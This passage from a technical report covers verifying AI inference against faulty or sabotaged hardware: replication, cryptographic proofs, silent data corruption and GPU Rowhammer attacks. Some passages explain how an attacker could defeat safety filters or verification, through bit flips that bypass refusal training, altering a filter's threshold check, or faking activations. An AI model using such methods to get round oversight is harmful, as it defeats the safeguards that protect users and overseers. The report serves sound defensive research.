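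Results were less consistent in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), where repeated GPU runs on the same input matched token for token in 16 of 20 cases. Cankaya's work suggests that the four mismatches probably have a cause that can be found, but an auditor who hasn't found it can't tell whether they came from tampering.

If exact agreement isn't possible, the verifier can check whether the differences are larger than the normal variation between honest runs. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's output with that of a trusted implementation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a token comparison of this kind, where both sides pick tokens with the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, it separated honest runs from runs with weights reduced to 4 bits, scoring over 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation.

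The verifier can also compare activations, which carry far more information per token than the text. Storing them all would take too much space, so several methods keep a short fingerprint. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) keeps only the largest activations and encodes them in a polynomial, which reduces 262 KB to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, the fingerprints detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms, and they worked across different types of GPU. The fingerprint in *DiFR* needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights.

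These are impressive numbers for catching a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model, but a hardware attack could look quite different. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the real model over it, and submit the resulting activations. The fingerprint would match even though the model never produced the text. Also comparing the tokens, using a seed the provider didn't choose, closes much of this gap.

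Spot checks work best against frequent faults. An auditor who re-runs a random 1% of replies has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 corrupted replies, but only a 1% chance if there is just one. The auditor also usually finds the fault after the system has sent the reply. Re-running a filter before releasing the text would catch the fault in time to prevent harm, but would require a second filter run for every request.

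### Proofs instead of repetition

Re-running a model requires a copy of its weights, which most developers won't hand over. A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check the computation without that copy. The server records the computation's intermediate numbers, publishes a hash (a short number that commits the server to that record), and then answers random questions about the record. As in Freivalds' test, random checks are likely to expose an error, because a record that contains one satisfies the equations for a correct computation at only a tiny share of the points the verifier might test.

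In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) generated proofs of complete replies from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. Solberg reports that proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with his own software. A single processor core can check the 4,096-token proof in 19 seconds without the weights. Under the usual idealised assumptions about the hash function, the chance of a false proof passing is about $2^{-103}$.

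Proof systems need exact arithmetic, so Solberg replaced the model's rounded numbers with integers. The integer model's first choice of token matched the usual 16-bit version's at only 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, however, the integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a maths test. A developer who adopted such a system would have to repeat the safety tests on the integer model, because a proof about that model doesn't apply to the 16-bit original.

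*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an older system, on a model with 7 billion parameters and compared it with a much lighter protocol that examines only a sampled path through the network. Checking took 2.36 seconds with zkLLM and about 12 milliseconds with the lighter protocol. *Seal, Then Sample* reached 70 billion parameters by proving only a few pieces of the computation. The largest model is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve handles it.

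| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB | One inference |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | A whole reply, including the random choice of tokens |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | 13.9 hours, mostly to compute the integer record | 4.3 MiB | Five of 163 pieces |
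| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens a second, in windows of 1,024 | 18.8 MB | By default, one token per window |

The last column matters as much as the size of the model. If a fault affects one piece out of 163 and the verifier checks five at random, the chance of picking the faulty one is 3%. FlashProve's default proof shows that one token was the model's most probable continuation, and a reply that somebody has cut short would be accepted as a genuine short reply. But FlashProve hides the weights and Sable doesn't. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak the weights of a closed model.

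With this much overhead, nobody is likely to prove the computation behind every reply of a large chatbot soon. Proving only the filter would take far less computation if the filter is a small separate model, and it would prevent a corrupt accelerator from changing the filter's verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" without detection. The linear probe is harder to prove because its inputs are the main model's activations. Its own sum is trivial to check, but a proof of its verdict also has to cover the main model up to the layer the probe reads.

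Training is much further from full verification. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the parts of training it covers takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds per 512-token piece, for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. At the slowest of these speeds, proving a run of one trillion tokens piece by piece would take about 8,000 years on the same equipment, so a verifier can only check a sample of the pieces. Repeating the training run also has problems. Veit cites an experiment in which 1,000 small networks, trained without a fixed order of additions, all ended up with different weights even though their training curves looked the same. He also cites a measurement in which forcing a fixed order on one common training operation cut its speed by up to 37.9%.

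### When both machines are wrong in the same way

Common-mode failure is the main weakness of replication. Two GPUs of one design have the same circuits, usually run the same firmware, and get their instructions from the same compiler. A particle strike will almost never affect both in the same way, but a design error will. Honeywell applied the modification that broke the 645's permission check to all its 645s, so any two of them would have produced the same wrong result.

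In Cankaya's measurements, cards of the same model from two different hosting companies gave identical bits, so any disagreement between such cards is a clear sign that something is wrong. But the cards agree because the order of additions inside the chip's multiplication units is fixed in silicon. A flaw in that silicon would also be the same on both cards, so comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

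A chip from another generation shares fewer circuits with the original, but its results no longer match exactly. An A100 and an H100, two successive NVIDIA designs, produce slightly different probabilities for the same input. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) could identify the hardware from the text of the replies alone, with perfect accuracy when the software always picked the most probable token. A verifier who compares the two chips' outputs has to allow for these differences, and an attacker may be able to hide small changes within that allowance.

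Rerunning a computation on another maker's chip makes the check more independent but usually produces more disagreement. Veit reports a comparison by Wen and colleagues, who ran 87,840 variants of AI models on five makers' chips. Against NVIDIA's H200, the outputs disagreed for 0.2% of the variants on AMD's chip, 0.4% on Intel's, 5.1% on Huawei's and 14.1% on Apple's. The researchers traced some of this disagreement to faulty operations, including 13 on Huawei's platform, four on AMD's and one on NVIDIA's. The NVIDIA fault is a good reason to mix makers, because another H200 with the same software would presumably have repeated it. In about 1,700 cases where a program read outside its data, the NVIDIA and Intel chips reported an error but AMD's returned plausible values.

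| Second machine | Agreement if nothing is wrong | Faults that both may share |
|---|---|---|
| The same chip, run again | Every bit, under fixed conditions | Nearly everything except a passing accident |
| Another card of the same model | Every bit, under fixed conditions | Design errors, firmware, compiler |
| Another generation, same maker | Small differences in the probabilities | Reused circuits and software libraries |
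| Another maker | 0.2% to 14.1% of model variants disagree | Possibly the factory or the memory supplier |
| An ordinary processor that emulates the GPU | Every bit, in Cankaya's tests | Errors copied into the emulator |

The more two machines differ, the less likely they are to share a defect, but the wider the tolerance has to be when comparing their results, which makes a small change easier to hide. Few companies make accelerators, which further limits the choice of machines.

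Emulation avoids the trade-off between using different hardware and getting exact agreement. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted every bit of the results from four types of NVIDIA GPU. He mostly tested it on separate blocks of a model with 4 billion parameters, and also ran one full pass through all 36 blocks. However, an ordinary processor is far too slow to check much traffic this way. The emulator also isn't completely independent of the GPU. For some functions, such as exponentials, he tried every possible input on a real GPU and stored the answers in a table, so the emulator would have copied any mistake the GPU's designers had made there. Comparing the table with correctly rounded values would reveal a gross error, since the GPU's normal approximations were off by at most two units in the last place.

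Integer models may be the better long-term solution. Solberg's integer model has only one correct output for each input and seed, so any working chip from any maker should reproduce it bit for bit.

### What the verifier still has to trust

Even with outside checking, a check still can't deserve more trust than the hardware that verifies it, but that hardware no longer has to be the accelerator. It can be one ordinary processor core, as in Solberg's measurements, and it is far easier to find several unrelated processors than several unrelated GPU clusters. In the miss-rate formula, using unrelated processors lowers the chance that one compromise defeats every check.

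A good proof also doesn't need a majority of honest verifiers. *VeriLLM* (2025) requires providers to commit to their intermediate results, then lets anyone re-run randomly chosen parts and challenge a mismatch. One honest verifier is enough, because it can show the others the evidence. Three corrupt machines out of five would win von Neumann's majority vote, but they couldn't produce a correct proof of a wrong calculation.

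The verifier's software needs the same scrutiny as its hardware. Solberg notes that a proof-checking program has confirmed the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but the code that implements it has only had ordinary testing. The user's own device or a separate gateway also has to act on the verifier's verdict and compare the text delivered with the text proved. Otherwise, a compromised machine that controls what reaches the user can ignore a rejected proof or send different text. A signed statement from the suspect accelerator can't replace this step.

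A valid proof also shows only that a particular set of weights, with a particular input and seed, produced a particular output, not that the weights are any good. If a filter never learned to recognise a certain kind of request, the server can still correctly prove that the filter classified such a request as safe. If corrupt hardware altered the weights before the developer committed to them, every later proof will confirm only what the altered model computed.

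## Hardware that errs without an attacker

Chips sometimes compute wrongly even when nobody has tampered with them. If the hardware raises no error signal, the program continues with the wrong result, which engineers call silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also lists milder outcomes of a hardware fault: the program's output may be unchanged, the hardware may repair the error, or the hardware may detect an error it can't repair and report it.

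Accidental hardware faults are the best evidence of how AI models perform when their hardware miscalculates. They also make sabotage harder to recognise, because a sabotaged chip can be mistaken for one of the many that are faulty by accident.

### Why a chip fails on some sums and not others

Some chips leave the factory with defects that the maker's tests missed. Others wear out because heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of their circuits. A circuit that is barely fast enough at its normal voltage may be too slow when the voltage dips. Particles from space can also strike a chip while it calculates. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how a particle hitting the multiplying circuits of NVIDIA's H100 flips one bit of a sum, and the chip then writes the wrong sum to memory. Error-correcting code, the extra bits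 that let memory repair small errors, cannot correct this sum because it protects whatever value the chip writes.

A defective circuit can give correct results most of the time. Suppose that in one adder, the wire that carries a 1 out of the lowest binary digit is stuck at 0. The adder still computes 4 + 3 = 7, which needs no carry, but it computes 5 + 3 = 6 because it loses the carry. It fails only when both numbers are odd, and the other adders on the chip work normally. If the wire is slow instead of stuck, the adder may fail only when the chip is hot.

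Real defects are just as selective. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. They tested four with faulty matrix multiplication in six number formats. All four gave correct results in both 16-bit formats, but each made errors in at least one other format. In another test, one GPU made mistakes in 32-bit arithmetic only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When they reran the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. This explains why the usual stress tests, which run generic calculations, missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs.

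### How many chips are bad

Two large operators reported the problem in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few "mercurial" processor cores per several thousand machines. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) described a data-centre application in which silent corruption left rows missing from a database, and warned that such errors can take months to debug.

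Later figures are close to one bad chip in a thousand. Meta (2025) reports that rate for silent corruption, compared with about one device in a million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) counted the chips in Google's fleet that passed factory tests but later corrupted data, and found between 318 and 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms. They consider these numbers a lower bound because their own tests also miss some bad chips.

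A defective chip still computes correctly nearly all the time. Mitra and colleagues added checks to thousands of training jobs on accelerators known to be defective. The median rate was 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days of checking.

Large training runs use so many chips that even rare errors add up. During 54 days of training Llama 3, a language model, on up to 16,000 GPUs, Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption, or 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions. Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues reported 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would have an incident about every five days, compared with every nine days for Llama 3.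 ByteDance's hardware may be no worse, because Lei and colleagues were running a detector designed to find silent corruption, while Meta's figure counts only interruptions that engineers traced to it.

Google and ByteDance disagree about why chips that work at first later go bad. Mitra and colleagues blame hidden manufacturing defects that get worse with use, because the failures come much earlier than they would expect from ageing. Zheng and colleagues blame ageing. At ByteDance, tests before deployment caught only 25% of the cases, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment. Timing alone can't settle the question, since both hidden defects and ordinary wear can take a year to show. Both explanations imply that a chip's failure after a year of good service isn't by itself a sign of tampering.

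### What the errors did to models

Engineers monitor a training run mainly through its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text. They also watch the gradients, the corrections to the model's weights calculated at each step. Some hardware errors show up clearly in these numbers. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traced occasional sudden jumps in the loss to one faulty GPU. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a case where wrong arithmetic on one machine pushed the overall size of the gradients to about a million.

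Even a visible jump in the loss can be hard to interpret. After one at ByteDance, engineers reran the training ten times from the same saved copy of the model. The loss jumped in six of the runs, often at a different step, and at least two runs showed nothing unusual. A software bug would normally cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware, which turned out to be at fault.

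Other errors leave no visible sign. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. Each was paired with a healthy machine, and identical models were trained on both, with the order of operations fixed so that any difference had to come from the hardware. At worst, the error in the gradients was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradients. When models were trained from scratch, the loss looked identical on the bad and healthy machines, yet the weights drifted steadily apart. On one bad machine, the model matched its healthy counterpart for 450 steps, then began to drift quickly.

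The drift itself may be fairly harmless. Ma and colleagues also gave a finished model, Mistral-7B, further training on multiple-choice questions. Models from most of the bad machines scored about as well as the model from the healthy machine. They also disagreed with it no more often than a second healthy model that had seen the same data in a different order. On one bad machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model scored 0% on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%.

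These experiments were short and used one machine at a time. In a real training run, one bad machine would contribute only a small part of each update to the weights, but it could keep doing so for weeks.

Experiments with artificial faults help explain why most errors have so little effect. An AI chip typically stores a number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped one bit position at a time in the matrix multiplications of a small model. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss, even though faults were far more frequent than in real hardware. An exponent bit that flips from 0 to 1 can multiply a number by 2, 256 or about 18 billion billion, depending on the bit's position.

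Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU and found that the exponent was the part of a number least affected. About half of the corrupted values were zero, and only 1% were infinite or not valid numbers, which software can easily catch. Part of the tolerance therefore seems to come from natural faults mostly missing the bits whose corruption does the most damage, which an attacker has no reason to avoid.

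### Does tolerance of accidents make sabotage harmless?

AI models usually seem to tolerate random errors, with some expensive exceptions. One could argue from this tolerance that a hardware compromise isn't a serious danger, but Meta disputes the premise, saying that training copes with only a limited subset of silent errors and that its resilience is inadequate in most realistic cases. The controlled experiments are more reassuring, although one of them ended with a useless model.

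The conclusion doesn't follow even from a stronger premise. A random fault does average harm, while an attacker can look for the fault that does the most. Let $h(f)$ be the harm from fault $f$, never less than zero, and let there be $N$ possible faults. The average harm is

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_f h(f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \max_f h(f) \le N\bar h$$

A low average therefore limits the worst case only to $N$ times that average, and $N$ is very large. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits that could flip. If a tester flips a million of them at random, one at a time, and sees no harm, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 flips in a million are harmful. That still allows up to about 384,000 harmful flips among the 128 billion, and an attacker may need only one. Random testing of this size can't rule out harmful flips, though it doesn't show that any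 exist. Because it flips one bit at a time, it also can't detect flips that do harm only in combination.

The damage from a fault depends on where it occurs as well as which bit it changes. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) put faults into different parts of small language models during training. The most lasting damage came from faults in the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. These faults barely moved the loss at first, so someone watching the loss would probably have missed them. Faults in several other parts caused larger jumps in the loss that faded as training went on.

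These studies measured harm mainly by the loss, the weights and the accuracy of answers, none of which shows whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Meta warns that corruption in a running model can bypass privacy or integrity policies, which is closer to the failure of safety checks that this report covers, but it doesn't describe a case.

The inference does hold for an attacker who can cause errors but can't aim them, and therefore has a low $q$ in the miss-rate formula. Such an attacker could still waste a lot of money. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for software bugs before they consider the hardware.

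### Telling sabotage from accident

Suppose a company runs 100,000 accelerators, of which 100 are defective by accident, and someone has sabotaged one more. The numbers are invented, but the defect rate of 1 in 1,000 is close to real ones. If every bad device is equally likely to be caught miscomputing, the chance that a caught device is the sabotaged one is 1/101, or about 1%.

This assumes the company knows there is a saboteur. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance that anyone has sabotaged a device, the figure falls to about one in 10,000.

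The odds of sabotage start at 1 to 100, and each new piece of evidence multiplies them by how much more often sabotage produces it than accident does. Suppose a fault repeats every time engineers replay the same input, and that this is true of 90% of sabotaged devices and 30% of accidentally faulty ones. The odds rise to 3 to 100, or about a 3% chance of sabotage. Suppose instead that a device makes mistakes only when a safety filter compares its score with the threshold, and that this is true of half of sabotaged devices but only one in 1,000 accidentally faulty ones. The odds rise to 5 to 1, or about an 83% chance.

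| Evidence | Typical of an accident | Typical of sabotage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on input | Errors follow an operation, a number format or a range of values | Errors follow a particular phrase, user or safety check | Accidental faults can also be very selective |
| Repeatability | Errors come and go with heat, voltage and workload | The same trigger works every time | Some accidental faults repeat every time, and a saboteur can add randomness |
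| Correlation across devices | Each device has its own pattern of errors | Many devices make the same error on the same input | An honest design error does this too, and a single altered chip has no twin |

Correlation is probably the most useful of these for detecting large-scale sabotage. Two chips with unrelated defects should almost never give the same wrong answer to the same input, so a match points to something the chips share, such as their design or firmware. Engineers would then have to work out whether someone introduced the error on purpose.

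In practice, few bad chips are examined this closely. Google sends fewer than 10% of the defective chips it detects back to their makers for detailed analysis. Diagnosis can take many engineers several months and often fails, so replacing the chip is usually cheaper. The makers couldn't reproduce any fault in 36% of the chips that Google did return. At these rates, the company in the example would return at most ten of its 101 bad devices, and the makers would be unable to reproduce a fault in about four of them. The sabotaged device might not be among the ten. Google picks the cases that look interesting, and a company that did the same should be more likely to include the sabotaged device if its fault is strange enough.

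Accidental faults can also disappear when engineers look for them. On two defective GPUs at ByteDance, the error rate fell when engineers added heavy monitoring, probably because the monitoring changed the timing of the work. Ma and colleagues saw errors become rarer on one machine when they checked its results more often. A hidden circuit that stays inactive during tests would produce a similar record, so an engineer who has seen many accidental faults disappear would have little reason to suspect one.

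The company doesn't always need to know the cause, because replacing a faulty device removes a single sabotaged chip as effectively as an accidentally defective one. Replacement doesn't help if the sabotage is in a design or firmware that the new device shares. An easy precaution would be to record the failing input and wrong output from every device before discarding it, so that engineers can look for matches later. This works only for devices caught miscomputing, and the 101 wouldn't include a sabotaged chip whose trigger hasn't occurred yet.

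## Memory errors an attacker can cause, and the limits of error correction

In a Rowhammer attack, an ordinary program reads its own data so rapidly that it flips bits in neighbouring memory it has no permission to change. These flips occur in weak memory cells, which an attacker can find and use again, whereas accidental faults can occur almost anywhere. Researchers at the University of Toronto first caused such flips on a separate graphics card in 2025. By August 2026 they could use these flips to take over a computer containing one type of workstation card, even with the card's error correction on.

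### Why reading one row disturbs the next

In DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, cells lie in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any bit in it. Each opening drains a little charge from cells in the rows next to it. After enough openings, a neighbouring cell loses so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) explains that some cells represent a 1 by being charged and others by being empty, so losing charge can turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1.

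Cells also lose charge on their own, so the memory controller refreshes every row many times a second. Each refresh also undoes the attacker's progress, so the flip has to happen between one refresh of a row and the next. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, measured this window at about 22 milliseconds on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 DRAM. A bank, a section of memory that can have only one row open at a time, typically needs about 45 nanoseconds between openings, so it can open rows about 490,000 times per window. In earlier tests they cite, DDR4 memory from ordinary computers flipped bits after about 10,000 openings, and a type used in phones after 4,800.

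Refreshing every row more often would give an attacker less time, but cutting the possible row openings between refreshes from 490,000 to 10,000 would take about 49 times as many refreshes, and programs can't use the memory while it refreshes. Chips therefore use target row refresh, which tracks rows that open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly bypassed it on both ordinary computers and GPUs.

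Memory is also becoming easier to disturb as makers shrink the cells. Yüksel and colleagues note that bits in chips from 2018 to 2020 can flip after about a tenth as many row openings as in chips from 2012 and 2013. They also found a related effect that travels along columns and can disturb as many as 3,072 rows at once, so refreshing only the nearest rows wouldn't stop it. A higher refresh rate would, but they estimate that it would cut the system's throughput by 42% and raise its energy use by 68%. Refreshing only the vulnerable rows would avoid most of that slowdown and extra energy use.

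### When a repair adds another error

Error-correcting code (ECC) repairs bits after they have flipped. For example, a small code has four data bits and four check bits. The first seven positions are numbered in binary from 001 to 111. The hardware sets the check bits to meet two conditions. First, the numbers of whichever of these seven positions hold a 1 must combine to 000. Each digit of the result is 1 if an odd number of those position numbers have a 1 in that place, and 0 otherwise. Second, the number of 1s in all eight positions must be even.

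When the hardware reads the data, it recalculates both results. Each flip in the first seven positions changes the combined number by that position's number and switches the count between even and odd.

| Positions that flip | Combined number | Count of 1s | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101, which is 5 | Odd | Flips position 5 back, so the data is right again |
| 3 and 5 | 110, which is 6 | Even | Reports an error that it can't repair |
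| 1, 2 and 4 | 111, which is 7 | Odd | Flips position 7, leaving four wrong bits, and records a successful repair |

The last row is the dangerous case because its three flips produce the same results as a single flip in position 7, so the hardware cannot tell the two apart.

NVIDIA hasn't published the error-correcting code used in its workstation GPUs. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from the errors they could cause that the code uses one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It corrected single-bit flips and reported double-bit flips. They observed one triple-bit flip with error correction on, and in that case the card flipped a fourth bit and logged a correctable error.

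Such a code may protect slightly less than its usual description, which is that it corrects every single bit flip and detects every double flip. For 128 data bits, that guarantee requires nine check bits, eight to give every position its own number and one to record whether the number of 1s is even or odd. A single byte has only eight. Either some double flips go undetected, or the code's layout differs a little from what Lin and colleagues inferred.

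### Why the position of a flip matters

As with accidental faults, the harm from an uncorrected flip depends greatly on whether it hits the exponent. The bfloat16 format (BF16) has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. It stores the exponent plus 127, so a weight of $2^{-6}$, or 0.015625, has the exponent bits 01111001 (121).

| Bit that flips | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
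| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.015747 | Less than 1% larger |
| Sign bit | −0.015625 | Same size, opposite sign |
| Lowest exponent bit | $2^{-7}$, or 0.0078125 | Half the size |
| Highest exponent bit | $2^{122}$, or about $5 \times 10^{36}$ | Larger by a factor of $2^{128}$ |

Any bfloat16 number with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit. Most weights are much smaller than 2, so flipping this one bit out of 16 makes nearly any weight enormous. When a matrix multiplication uses the corrupted weight, the term containing it will usually be far larger than the rest of the sum.

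GPUHammer was the first to demonstrate this with real flips in a separate GPU's memory. On an RTX A6000 with ECC off, Lin and colleagues caused eight flips across four banks. They then used flips of this kind on five image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet50, whose weights were stored in another 16-bit format. In that format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a small number from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 65,536, so $2^{-6}$ becomes 1,024. A single flip reduced the classifiers' accuracy by 56% to 80%. According to the GPUHammer website, the team found no flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100, and differences between memory makers, individual chips or temperatures might explain the result on the 3080.

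An operator would soon notice a classifier that had lost most of its accuracy, and could detect a safety filter that called everything safe by counting its flags. Making a language model stop refusing while it still writes useful answers takes more selective changes. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which 5 to 25 flipped bits were enough to bypass a language model's safety training. That is very few for a model with billions of weights, but the attacker has to flip particular bits, and Rowhammer can flip only those stored in weak memory cells.

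Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found in *FATCAT* that physically induced faults made small models on edge devices stop refusing harmful requests. Edge devices run a model locally instead of in a data centre.

### From wrong weights to control of the computer

In July 2025, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on ECC in response to GPUHammer (The Hacker News, 2025). AMD also relied on ECC for its GDDR6 cards, writing in its *GPUHammer* notice that ECC would either correct or report the corruption. This advice was reasonable at the time because all the flips seen until then were single-bit. NVIDIA's newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC inside the memory chips use it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

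ECC is optional on older workstation cards. It takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Two cloud providers whose cards the Toronto team examined left ECC off by default.

Three more attacks appeared in spring 2026 that went beyond spoiling a model's weights. They corrupted the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use, and so gained access to other programs' memory. Hu, Brown and colleagues presented GDDRHammer, and Wan, Guo and colleagues presented GeForge, which also worked on the RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports 1,171 bit flips on that card. Both attacks reached the computer's main memory and took control of it, but only if the IOMMU was off. This unit limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

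The third attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked with the IOMMU on. A program with no special permissions gained full control of the host computer through an RTX A6000, again with ECC off. The team also read secret keys from a cryptography library and copied a language model's weights out of the GPU's memory.

The team also reduced image classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single instruction in the copy of an NVIDIA mathematics library in GPU memory. The weights stayed intact, so comparing them with the originals would not have revealed the change. An attacker with this much access could presumably also change the instructions that compare a safety filter's score with its threshold, although the team didn't try it.

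### Why error correction held, and then didn't

ECC stopped all four of these attacks. GPUThor, which the Toronto team published in August 2026, got past it by causing far more bit flips. Lin and colleagues compiled the flip counts in the table, which all come from the RTX A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per GB | Control of the host | Works with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | No | No |
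| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Yes, with the IOMMU off | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Yes, even with the IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Yes, with the IOMMU off | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Yes, even with the IOMMU on | Yes |

The A5000, another workstation card, was even more vulnerable, with about 377,000 bit flips per GB. The strongest comparable attack on ordinary computer memory caused 550,000 per GB, which is not far above that.

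Some simple probability explains why the number of flips matters so much. Suppose that $N$ flips land at random among $M$ groups of 16 bytes. The expected number of groups with two flips is about

$$\frac{N^2}{2M}$$

and the number with three is about $N^3/6M^2$. Ten times as many flips therefore produce a hundred times as many double errors and a thousand times as many triple ones.

A bank on the A6000 has about 8.4 million such groups. With GPUHammer's two flips per bank, a double error would occur in about one bank in four million, and the whole card has only 384. With GPUThor's 14,311 flips per bank, the formula predicts about 12 double errors in every bank. Lin and colleagues searched four banks on each of four cards, and their counts are close to what random scattering would produce:

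| Card | Flips per bank | Double errors predicted | Double errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 10 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 266 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 49 | 53 |

They counted 387 double errors and two triple errors, both triples on the A5000. ECC was off for these counts, so they show the errors the code would have faced. The agreement suggests that the attack doesn't need a special way to place flips side by side. If someone finds a way to cause several times more flips on a card, the number of errors this code can't handle should rise much faster than the number of flips.

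The team then repeated the experiment with ECC on, using the only card they owned, an A6000. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, about one per hour of the attack, and one triple error that ECC silently "corrected" to a wrong value. Either kind was enough to take control of the host, after about four days of preparation.

A memory error can help an attacker even when the card detects it. When the card finds an error it can't repair, it stops every program and needs a reset, but programs on the GPU can keep running for about 10 milliseconds first. In that time an attacker's program can use the corrupted data. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in a suitable place for the attack. A reset can take around 20 minutes on a cloud machine, so an attacker who only wants to cause disruption could keep the card out of service for more than five hours a day. After 18 hours the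 card's own records marked it as defective.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that the takeover works on all four cards with ECC on, but the team demonstrated this only on the A6000. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them switch ECC on. The A5000 would probably be an easier target, given its 306 double errors, but the A4000 and A4500 had far fewer.

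### NVIDIA's new advice

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, passed the notice's contents on to the sites in its network. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete protection. It advises operators to use ECC together with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. For work that needs higher assurance, it recommends data-centre products. A driver update alone can't fully fix the problem.

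According to the notice, a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. The experiment supports "limit" better than "block". With the IOMMU off, an attacker could use 27 of the errors on the A6000 to take over the host (the 26 detected errors and the silent one), while with it on, only the silent one was usable. This is a large improvement because silent errors are rare.

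The IOMMU also does not protect the memory that a safety check depends on. It limits the GPU's access to the host computer's memory, but the weights of a model, and of any filter on the same card, are in the GPU's own memory. An attacker may not need to take over the host to weaken a filter.

### Who could do this, and to which chips

All these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the GPU. Someone who types prompts into a chatbot can't do that unless the system runs user-supplied code with access to the GPU. More likely attackers are another customer sharing the GPU or the author of software that the operator installs. The Next Web also includes AI agents, since developers often let them run code in a sandbox on a machine with a GPU.

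The confirmed results are also limited to one generation of GDDR6 cards, which NVIDIA sells for workstations and desktops. In the GPUThor tests, Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on several other cards, including the A10 (also GDDR6, from the same generation), the newer L4 and L40, and the RTX 4090. They tested only 1 GB of memory on each card, using access patterns developed for the A4000 to A6000. These cards may have better protection against Rowhammer or less vulnerable memory, or they may just need a different attack.

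The largest models mostly run on data-centre accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips. When Lin and colleagues wrote the GPUBreach paper, they knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with HBM. Since then, GPUThor has caused no bit flips on an A30, the only HBM card in its tests, and The Next Web has reported that NVIDIA saw none on cards with HBM2e, a later version.

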